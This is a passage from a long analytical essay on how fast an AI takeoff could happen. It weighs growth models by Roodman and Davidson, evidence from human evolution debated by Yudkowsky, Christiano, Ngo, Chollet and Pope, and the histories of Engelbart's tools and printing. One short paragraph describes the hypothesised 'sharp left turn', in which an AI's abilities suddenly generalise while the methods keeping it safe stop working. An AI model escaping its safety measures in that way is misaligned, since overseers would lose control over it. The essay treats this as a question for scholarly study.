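where φ below 1 means that a given number of people raise technology by a smaller percentage as it advances. If population grows at a constant rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n/(1−φ). With n at 1 percent and φ at one-half, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If n falls to zero, the growth of technology gradually fades away. An earlier post about the same research, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, points out that these models are therefore not surprised that growth has failed to speed up since 1880. They also predict that growth will slow down this century as population levels off,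 unless something replaces the missing researchers.

AI could be that replacement. If machines could do everything that workers do, an economy could use its output to make more workers, as it did before 1880. Hanson's argument about factories that make their own labour already includes this step. In the model Y = A·K, where Y is output and K is capital, output grows at a steady rate if technology, A, stays the same. But if the machines also do research, A rises and growth speeds up. Suppose a unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, capital grows by 6 percent a year. Once research has doubled A, capital grows by 12 percent a year.

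Growth can still speed up even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose the researchers are machines, and each doubling of technology takes four times as many of them as the last. Their number then has to double twice for each doubling of technology. But their growth rate doubles whenever technology does, so each doubling of technology takes about half as long as the one before. If the researchers were people whose numbers grew at a constant rate, every doubling would take the same time.

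This comparison with history therefore rests on a specific cause, unlike Hanson's. But the cause gives more support to a forecast of acceleration than to any particular date. Before 1880, the loop ran through children, who take about 20 years to become workers. A factory might make a machine worker in weeks, or a shortage of chips and electricity might delay production for years. We can't estimate either length of time from past population growth.

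### Roodman's curve

Even so, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) used the past to estimate a date. Its data are estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, because older figures are even more conjectural. The first estimate, $1.6 billion, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Roodman fitted a curve in which the growth rate can rise with output, and added random shocks using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing stock options. In this model, a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects the size of the economy, and therefore its growth, in every later century.

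Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of thousands of histories simulated with the fitted model. Of the simulated paths that start in 10,000 BC, half have reached infinity by 1527. For paths that start from actual output in 2019, the median year for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is negligible.

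In Roodman's figures, output is $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, about 61 times as much. That implies a b of about 0.56, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. A takeoff along this curve would be slow by Christiano's test, because output would more than quadruple in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Any smooth curve of this kind passes the test if b is no more than 2, because each doubling then takes at least a quarter as long as the one before it. Hanson's forecast, however, fails the test.

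The curve fits two recent periods poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after the earlier surge was included in the data. Since 1990, output has been surprisingly low four times in a row. If the model were right, surprisingly high and low values would occur in random order. The run of high values suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation, and the run of low values is what one would expect if the loop between output and population had broken.

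According to Davidson, models like Roodman's typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 percent a year. Davidson built a version that accounts for the recent slowdown by starting from the actual rate of about 3.5 percent, and it predicts explosive growth about 40 years later.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources to his model that the economy uses up faster than they recover, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. He also concludes that another economic explosion is likely if the long-term pattern continues, most plausibly because of AI.

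A newer version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same median year, 2047. It presents the result as an outside view, a forecast from the historical record that ignores the details of the present. The corresponding inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. The agreement between the two versions adds little support, since they use largely the same history. The curve describes growth when output can produce more workers, so there is little reason to expect the world to return to it without machines that can replace people. The 2047 date does not forecast when such machines will exist.

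### How much the early record can show

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. When he estimated b from population data up to 1700, the result ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth.

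On this account, the growth rate may have changed greatly once, or twice if farming counts. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial societies that might have caused the change, including energy sources, education, the speed of transport, legal institutions and organised research. He also cites the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that expanding trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap. That made it worth inventing labour-saving machines, which then made further growth possible. Garfinkel doesn't find population size a very satisfying explanation for such changes. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth also emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

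Paul Christiano, who proposed the test for slow takeoffs, defended the single curve in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He argued that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable values and still fits the data since 1500 badly. His simplest argument is that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates put that earlier growth at only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that the argument needs a reliable figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would mean a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is closer to the estimates. An error of about a factor of two in the AD 1 figure could therefore remove most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500.

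Roodman replied that Garfinkel's test of whether b equals 1 is too strict, because any value above zero makes growth accelerate towards infinity. This is a good point. Garfinkel's own range for b includes zero but also reaches 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate for output, so the data before 1700 can't distinguish steady growth from a strong acceleration.

Roodman also objected that neither side can say history "roughly" fits its story without defining how large and how regular the errors may be. Otherwise, an author can make any curve fit any data by calling every gap noise. An explicit statistical model prevents this by assuming, for example, that the errors are independent. A long run of errors in the same direction is then evidence against the curve, as it was when Roodman fitted his own model to nineteenth-century data. He accepted that growth may really have accelerated in bursts, and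 that with data this poor, elaborate mathematics may achieve no more than verbal argument.

Explicit fitting can show where a model fails, but the population figures for 5000 BC are still guesses. Garfinkel's critique therefore succeeds against using the ancient record to choose b, and so against using it to date a takeoff. It weakens the argument about machine workers much less. Davidson gets accelerating growth from models that economists designed for the period since 1900, which use no ancient data, just by assuming that machines can replace labour well enough. And if the Industrial Revolution was a single change with causes that nobody fully understands, that gives us little reason to rule out another.

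### Davidson's forecast

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate and fast enough to double output every 2.6 years. In the report's conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. This combines a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. In the guide to the appendices, Davidson puts the overall probability at about 30 percent. The two estimates are compatible because the first is only a minimum, but they leave quite different impressions.

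Some common objections don't persuade him. One is that growth of 30 percent would be far outside all experience, but the same was true of 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent around 1900. A somewhat better objection is that economists don't expect explosive growth. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert was at least 90 percent sure that income per head would rise by less than 5 percent a year on average. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century, and didn't ask about advanced AI.

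Davidson takes the lack of early signs more seriously. If the whole economy were about to grow by 30 percent a year, some large part of it should already be growing that fast. Manufacturing, for example, outpaced the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution affected economy-wide figures. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data on productivity, wages and investment. Five of his seven tests found no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two found movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson concluded in 2021 that explosive growth was unlikely within 20 years. But Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, so his tests don't cover the economic effects of later AI systems.

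### When a few tasks hold back the rest

The most serious economic objection is that even if machines learn to do nearly everything, the remaining tasks, which economists sometimes call weak links, might still limit growth. Davidson says that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this in a 2017 model in which some tasks are essential but hard to improve. If even one essential task isn't automated, it can prevent explosive growth, however productive machines become at everything else.

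An example shows how strong this limit is. Suppose making one unit of a product takes 100 tasks, each needing an hour of human work, and none can be skipped. Machines then take over 90 of the tasks at almost no cost. The workers move to the other ten, so each unit needs ten hours of human work instead of 100, and output rises tenfold. Making the machines a thousand times faster would not raise output any further, because each unit would still need those ten hours.

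| Tasks that machines do | Maximum rise in output | Time to reach it at 30 percent growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 2 times | 2.6 years |
| 90 of 100 | 10 times | 9 years |
| 99 of 100 | 100 times | 18 years |
| 999 of 1,000 | 1,000 times | 26 years |

The last column shows that an economy can grow explosively even if its size is ultimately limited. One that automated 99 percent of its tasks could do so for 18 years before the last 1 percent stopped it. The rate of growth depends on how quickly automation spreads. In this example, output doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves, so growth of 2 percent a year requires that share to halve every 35 years, and growth of 30 percent requires it to halve every 2.6 years. This also answers the objection that a century of automation has failed to speed up growth. Automation at a steady pace produces steady growth, so growth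 speeds up only if automation spreads faster than it used to. Davidson draws the same conclusion from the 2017 model, in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while.

The example exaggerates by assuming that extra work on one task can never make up for less work on another. Firms can often redesign a product or process to avoid a slow step. They would also have a growing incentive to do so, because if machine work costs almost nothing, nearly all spending goes on the steps that still need people. Davidson adds that a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough to start explosive growth.

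Some tasks, such as caring for the elderly, might stay with people because customers want a person to do them. This would hold back measured output, since care would become a large part of what people spend their money on. But it needn't hold back a takeoff in the wider sense. Designing chips and building power stations don't require human carers, so the production of machines and research could still accelerate. A bottleneck in that production would matter far more. For instance, if every new design needed a year-long physical experiment, a million extra machine researchers could run more experiments at once but couldn't make any of them finish sooner.

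Davidson lists several more possible limits of this second kind, such as mining and transporting materials, regulation, and the time people need to adjust to new technology. He counters that China's economy has grown by 10 percent a year, some businesses grow by 30 percent, and populations of living things can grow even faster. These examples show that rapid growth is possible for part of the economy or with technology from elsewhere, but not that the whole world could sustain it while having to invent everything new. Davidson thinks it less than 50 percent likely that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent a year, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

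## The view that human evolution points to a fast takeoff

The economic growth since the first farms came from people whose brains hardly changed, but an AI could improve the equivalent of its own brain. Yudkowsky therefore looks for evidence in human evolution, during which brains did improve. In a few million years, natural selection turned an ape with roughly a chimpanzee's abilities into a species that has landed on the Moon. The later part of that change took no longer than the earlier part. He concludes that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it approached the human level, and that the progress of an AI able to make the improvements itself would speed up sharply.

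### What a larger brain brought

Yudkowsky says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning how neurons are organised and what they compute. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size alone had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much sooner. Human ancestors went from an ape's abilities to ours with a modest increase in brain size, not a hundredfold one. This is evidence against one argument for a slow takeoff, that each further step in intelligence needs many times more computing power than the last.

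The growth of the human brain is also evidence about the value of extra thinking. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking for 19 percent. If extra thinking had little value, later generations would have evolved smaller brains and used the energy for something else, such as fighting disease. But brains became larger, so extra thinking must still have helped people to leave descendants. Yudkowsky grants that this gives only a direction and doesn't show how much ability a brain gains when it doubles in size.

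His figures date from 2013, and biologists would now adjust some of them. *Australopithecus* was an upright ape with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and its oldest known fossils are about 4.2 million years old. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* at least 300,000 years ago.

| Quantity | Yudkowsky's figure | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a human brain relative to a chimpanzee's | about 4 times | about 3.5 times by volume, 3 times by neurons |
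| Time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* | 3.2 million years | about 2.2 million years |
| Time from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.8 million years | about 1.7 million years |
| Correlation of brain size with IQ among people | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |

None of these changes weakens his argument, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that brains then stopped growing. People 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and Neanderthals' brains may have been larger. One possible reason is that bigger heads make childbirth more dangerous, a constraint an AI would not face. Another is that more brain tissue no longer added enough intelligence to be worth its energy, and something similar could limit an AI. A third is that extra intelligence no longer led to more surviving children. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intellect awed his colleagues,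 had only one child. We can't determine from fossils which reason is right.

### Whether each step was harder than the last

If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, its evolution should have slowed near the human level. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also acknowledges that these names mark arbitrary points in the fossil record. The comparison would mean little if the earlier step had brought ten times as much improvement as the later one.

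Brain volume provides a rough check. It was about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* and is about 1,350 in modern humans, while early *Homo erectus* skulls range from roughly 600 to 850. With the larger *Homo erectus* figure, brain volume doubled every 2.4 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and every 2.5 million years between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. With the smaller figure, the doubling time fell from 5.3 million years to 1.5 million. Neither figure suggests a large slowdown before brains reached their present size. Even the slowest doubling is about six times as fast as the 34-million-year doubling that Hanson estimated for the largest animal brains.

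But elapsed time may be a poor measure of how much selection took place. Once hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) competed mainly through their wits, selection on brains probably became stronger. Equal times could then hide a rising amount of effort. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified and answers with a result from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about

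2·ln(N)/s generations

where N is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, its chance would be 0.06 percent and it would need about 2.2 million years, longer than the whole period since *Homo erectus* appeared. Yudkowsky infers that mutations affecting intelligence must have kept bringing sizeable benefits, because otherwise its evolution would nearly have stopped.

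Two points weaken this inference. Geneticists have found that differences in intelligence among people today depend on thousands of gene variants, each with a tiny effect. Selection can change such a trait quickly by making many variants slightly more common at once, even if none of them spreads to everybody. The formula also measures benefits in descendants, not in intelligence. As Yudkowsky notes, if people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a small mental improvement could bring a large reproductive advantage.

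He also argues from the fact that a single species dominates the world through intelligence. He reasons that if progress became much harder at higher levels, the leaders should have slowed down and other species should have caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest. But Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, so the leading species had close competitors until very recently. These competitors shared most of our recent ancestry, so they aren't evidence that chimpanzees were catching up, but their extinction partly explains the present gap between humans and other animals.

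The fossil timeline is therefore better evidence than either of these supporting arguments. It makes a severe slowdown before the human level unlikely, unless selection on brains became many times stronger in the last two million years.

### From natural selection to self-improvement

Evolution improved brains from the outside, in that an ape's intelligence did little to speed up the mutations that would make its descendants cleverer. Yudkowsky applies the case to AI by keeping the difficulty of each improvement the same but letting the mind improve itself.

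A simple equation shows what difference this makes. Let I be intelligence and E the total effort that has gone into improving it, and suppose that I = E^p. If p is 1, equal amounts of effort bring equal gains. If p is below 1, gains become harder to find. Selection that supplies the same effort every year then raises intelligence in a straight line when p is 1. But if an AI supplies the effort, and its effort per year is r·I, then

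dI/dt = p·r·I^(2 − 1/p)

This has the same form as the equation for exponential and hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b equal to 1 − 1/p.

| Value of p | Growth under steady outside effort | Growth when the AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | slows down | straight line |
| 1 | straight line | exponential |
| 2 | speeds up | hyperbolic, each doubling 71 percent as long as the last |

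Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing a straight line or a moderate acceleration, which implies a p of 1 or slightly more, though he allows that stronger selection might explain the acceleration. He expects an AI either to stall because it isn't yet clever enough to make useful changes to itself, or to break through and improve ever faster. In the equation, however, a p of 1 gives only exponential growth. Whether that growth takes days or decades depends on r, the useful effort that an AI of a given intelligence supplies each year, and the fossils provide no information about r.

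The step also assumes that engineers will find the path at least as easy as evolution did. Yudkowsky has good reasons for thinking so in general. For example, evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless and evolution can't plan ahead, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. He has less support for assuming that the relative difficulty of the steps will be the same for engineers as it was for evolution. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, so human intelligence looks like a small addition to an ape's.

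This expectation is reasonable if engineers build something like an ape's brain first. But chess programs beat the world's best players without one. Engineers may reach some human abilities long before they reach others that every ape has, and the distance between two species is then a poor guide to how much work remains. Yudkowsky himself suggests that if the last step did prove hard, it would probably be because engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by methods that didn't carry over to the rest of human thought.

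### Why our own existence could mislead us

Anyone who studies the evolution of intelligence belongs to a species that evolved it. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and nobody exists on the countless planets where it didn't. In that case, our own history might make a very unlikely event look easy.

Yudkowsky explains the effect with lockpickers. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or more on average. A few people will succeed by luck. Among them, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who spent much longer on it ran out of time. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the winners' times which locks were harder, but would see that the hard locks opened at times scattered across the whole five hours.

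Hanson applied this reasoning to the history of life. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps, then on a planet where all of them happened, they should be spread out over billions of years. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about seven million years ago. With five such steps scattered at random over five billion years, the chance that a particular gap between them would be that short is about 0.7 percent. Counting from the first great apes, perhaps 20 million years ago, raises the chance to only about 2 percent. The evolution from apes to humans therefore probably did not require a very unlikely step, though earlier developments, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, may have.

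This is one of the stronger parts of Yudkowsky's case. It removes one reason to suspect that the step from ape to human was far harder than the fossils suggest, though it depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence. It gives no estimate of how long engineers would take to make the same step.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano accepts that humans became far more powerful in a short time, but he attributes this to a change in what selection favoured. Chimpanzees gain little from being good at technology or at learning from each other, because they have little technology or knowledge to use. So simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could remain unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly.

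An animal breeder could produce the same pattern. If someone bred dogs for coat colour for a hundred generations and then for speed, running times would hardly change until the switch and then fall sharply, even though speed had not become easier to improve. Christiano argues that AI developers are different because they want useful systems at every stage. They would adopt simple, valuable changes early, so usefulness should rise smoothly.

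In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides this reply into two claims and gives what he calls very rough probabilities for them. He estimates a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that AI developers will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes.

Ngo also gives three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He puts 45 percent on Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour it, 15 percent on culture being too complicated for animals to evolve given their other abilities, and 40 percent on culture not being very useful to a species until its other mental skills are good enough. Knowledge lasts only if people copy it accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, the expected length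 of the chain of learners is 1/(1 − q).

| Chance of correct copying | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Each extra point of accuracy is worth more than the one before. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore suddenly increase what a group knows, even with no change in what selection favoured. Ngo takes this as a reason to think AI abilities might also increase quickly.

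He also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticizing them, in 1969. Researchers also leave the details of a modern AI system to a training method they choose, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody understands well. If researchers discover an overlooked idea only after computing power has grown a hundredfold, it might bring a much larger jump than it would have earlier.

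A comment in the discussion headed *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* answers that this misses Christiano's main point. It argues that developers needn't be cleverer than evolution, because even clumsy developers would make fairly smooth progress in usefulness if they kept testing for it, whereas evolution never tested for the ability to build a civilisation. This is persuasive for changes that help a little as soon as someone adopts them, but less so for changes that bring no benefit until several parts are in place, since a test for usefulness would not pick out the unfinished parts.

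Yudkowsky instead replies that selection for chipping stone tools and outwitting other people produced brains that could also do nuclear physics, with few genetic changes. He concludes that there must be designs in which a small change adds a wide range of abilities, regardless of what selection favoured. He thinks AI developers could find such a design without first building one that is nearly as useful.

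Christiano's reply is a good argument against predicting a sudden jump, but it doesn't suggest that progress will be slow. If selection favoured intelligence for only part of the last seven million years, the improvement took even less selection than the dates imply. An engineer who aimed at intelligence from the start might make rapid progress, with useful systems appearing along the way. Ngo observes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

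### Brains or culture

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the programming library Keras, also objected to the comparison. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that improving the brain alone would leave the limits set by these other parts in place. Civilisation has been improving its own ability to solve problems for thousands of years, and Chollet saw no reason why better brains would change the character of that process.

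The dates give him some support. People have had brains of modern size for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only about the last 12,000, or 4 percent of that time. The anthropological study *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for obtaining food. Much of the technological gap between chimpanzees and people today therefore opened after the human brain reached its modern size.

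Population numbers give a crude estimate of how much of humanity's success came from better brains and how much from accumulated knowledge. About four million people may have been alive 12,000 years ago, compared with perhaps a million chimpanzees around 1900. More than eight billion people are alive today. By this measure, better brains multiplied the population by four and accumulated knowledge multiplied it by about two thousand. The measure understates the contribution of brains, since hunter-gatherers had already spread across most of the world and chimpanzees had never left tropical Africa. But it shows how easily someone comparing a modern human with a chimpanzee can credit the brain with gains that came from 12,000 years of accumulated knowledge.

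Yudkowsky answered Chollet the same year, arguing mainly that using culture also takes the right kind of brain. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't become scientists. The psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes that learned signs instead of speech did much better, but none came close to mastering a human language.

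These experiments show that culture can't replace a human brain, but Chollet could agree and still hold that a better brain than ours would gain little by itself. Researchers who study human evolution are similarly divided over why human culture far exceeds that of any other species. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe one family of theories in which humans accumulate more complex culture mainly because individuals evolved greater intelligence, and contrast it with a rival kind of explanation.

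In 2013, Yudkowsky considered a related objection, that humans may have crossed a threshold when they became able to build on one another's knowledge. A species can cross that threshold only once, so even a much better brain might never bring a comparable gain again. He replied that humans may be only slightly past it. People have to explain what they know slowly, in words, and every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. AI systems could copy a complete skill exactly, or make a thousand copies of their best researcher.

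Yet the first small step across a threshold can matter more than all the later ones. Yudkowsky gives an example in which results depend on the largest body of thinking that individuals can combine. A thousand individuals who share 1 percent of their thinking could then outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything could not outdo a hundred million who share 1 percent. Better sharing among AI systems would be an advantage, but human history doesn't show how large.

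### Cleverer people without new brains

Human mental performance has also improved more recently, without a new kind of brain. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade. This trend, known as the Flynn effect, was much too fast to result from genetic change. Over a hundred years it would amount to 30 points, enough to move an average person into the top few percent by the standards of the earlier generation.

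Schooling is one likely cause of the rise in test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises scores by one to five points. Other suggested causes include better nutrition, less childhood disease and more practice with abstract problems. The gains were much larger on some kinds of test than on others, so mental abilities probably didn't all improve equally.

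This is evidence for Chollet's view that surroundings can greatly change what a given brain can do. It is also a small test of the feedback loop. Scores rose at a fairly steady rate and then levelled off or fell in several rich countries, even though people with higher scores became teachers, doctors and researchers, who could have made the next generation's scores rise faster. In Yudkowsky's terms, the reinvestment factor k for this loop was below 1. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers in Norway, so the decline there did not come from changes in which families had children.

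He could reply that nobody in the loop could change the brain itself. A teacher can improve what a pupil learns but can't give the pupil more neurons or make them fire faster, and he expects an AI to make changes of that kind. On this view, the levelling-off reflects a limit on what education can do for a fixed brain, and it would apply to AI only if AI systems also couldn't alter their own design.

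### Learning that outlives the learner

In a newer reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) proposes a specific cause for the human jump and examines whether it is present in AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope starts with the difference between evolution and learning during a lifetime.

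In most species, each generation collectively carries out billions of steps of learning and then dies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another version of the essay, explains that death wipes out nearly everything the animals learned. Only their genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes those very slightly each time. Once humans could teach one another well enough, each generation could begin with much of what the last had discovered, so a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost began to accumulate.

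Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste for a later system to recover, because the results of training stay in the system's weights, which developers can copy or train further. Ngo similarly concludes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that gaining access to culture won't give later systems another large boost. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulated knowledge, whereas developers train AI on human language and culture from the start.

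This is the most effective reply because it identifies what changed in the human case and shows that AI has already received most of the benefit. It leaves some room for a smaller version of the same jump. An AI system may work out something useful during a task and lose it when the task ends, unless someone saves the result or uses it in later training. If millions of copies could keep and share everything they learned, abilities might rise quickly. But developers can recover this lost learning gradually, so the gain need not come all at once.

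Pope's argument also addresses only one route to a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI could improve very quickly if it did AI research or gathered its own training data. Neither possibility depends on AI development resembling human evolution, so evidence for either has to come from AI itself.

### Large gains without a timetable

Human evolution shows that large gains in ability are possible without enormous increases in brain size. It also makes it unlikely that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve at some point between ape and human. It isn't direct evidence about what happens above the human level, since no animal has surpassed it. Yudkowsky relies on other evidence there, noting that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He therefore sees no reason to think that human brains are close to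 the best possible design. That is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but it leaves open how hard the improvements would be to find.

The comparison with human evolution doesn't give a takeoff speed in years, because nobody knows how to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.7 million years, or 68,000 generations of 25 years each. If one AI experiment made as much progress as one generation, 68,000 experiments in a row would take 186 years at a day each or 47 days at a minute each, and the fossil record gives no reason to prefer either figure. Running many experiments at once might shorten both times, and needing several experiments to match one generation would lengthen them.

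## The view that AI resembles earlier aids to thought

People have found several ways to think better without changing their brains. Writing let them keep more knowledge than anyone could remember, printing made that knowledge cheap to copy, and computers took over much of the work of calculating and searching. Each invention also helped people invent other things, so a version of the loop behind an AI takeoff has existed for about five thousand years, but none of these inventions set off runaway progress. If AI is like them, its benefits may be enormous but will probably arrive over decades, through the work of many people. Some of these inventions are recent enough for historians to measure their effects in years, which nobody can do with the evolution of the brain.

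### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson made this argument in November 2008, at the start of the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He began with tools that improve other tools, such as an accurate lathe that can cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. Several kinds of tool can also improve one another in a loop. If the loop is short and the effects are strong, they may all improve quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die down soon, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

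He then imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for money. It believes it has found a set of tools that are extraordinarily good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them in private, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to take over most of the world's industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance, and why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small team's AI.

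The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, linked text, email and video conferencing.

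If a head start on self-improving tools could let a small group pull away from everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen a modern computer. He argues that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.

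This is good evidence about whether one team can get far ahead, but not about how fast a whole field improves. Other people took up Engelbart's ideas, and the computer industry became a very large UberTool. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, and nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand. Even so, the time it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double stayed at roughly two years for about four decades. That growth was very fast, but it was exponential, not hyperbolic. If better computers had made chip design speed up without limit, each doubling should have taken less time than the one before.

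### What printing changed

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and printing made books much cheaper and more plentiful. In 1483 a press in Florence charged three florins to print 1,025 copies of a text by Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. According to Our World in Data, that made each copy about 341 times cheaper. Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts it had produced in the fourteenth century.

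The effect becomes smaller as the measure gets broader, though.

| Measure | Effect of printing |
|---|---|
| Cost of duplicating one text, 1483 | about 341 times lower |
| Output of books per unit of labour, over 200 years | about 20 times higher |
| Price of books, 1450 to 1500 | two-thirds lower |
| Growth rate of book production | about 2.4 times higher |
| Growth of cities with early presses, 1500 to 1600 | 60 percent faster |
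| Income per head across the economy | none that economists can detect |

The growth rate in the fourth row comes from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, which estimates that output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose from about 0.7 to 1.6 percent, whereas Hanson's jumps between growth modes multiplied the world economy's growth rate by 60 to 250. The two doubling times are only approximate. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains that the underlying estimates count individual copies of manuscripts but only titles or editions of printed books, so any comparison depends on the average number of copies per edition.

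One reason the effect shrinks is that copying was only part of the work. Somebody still had to write the book, the printer needed paper and buyers, and most people couldn't read. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, attribute the rise in production after 1450 to higher literacy as well as lower prices. They also find that book production had grown by around 1 percent a year on average over thirteen centuries, enough to double output every 70 years. Printing therefore accelerated an industry that was already growing.

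The best evidence that printing helped the wider economy comes from Dittmar (2011), *Information Technology and Economic Change*, which compared European cities that had printing presses before 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had no earlier advantage, but they grew 60 percent faster over the next century. For example, if a city without a press grew by 30 percent, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48 percent.

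Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. To check this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where at first only a few men knew how to print. Cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier, and distance from Mainz had not been related to growth before printing. Cities that got presses because they were close to Mainz therefore provide a fairer test than cities that printers picked for their prospects. The effect was still large.

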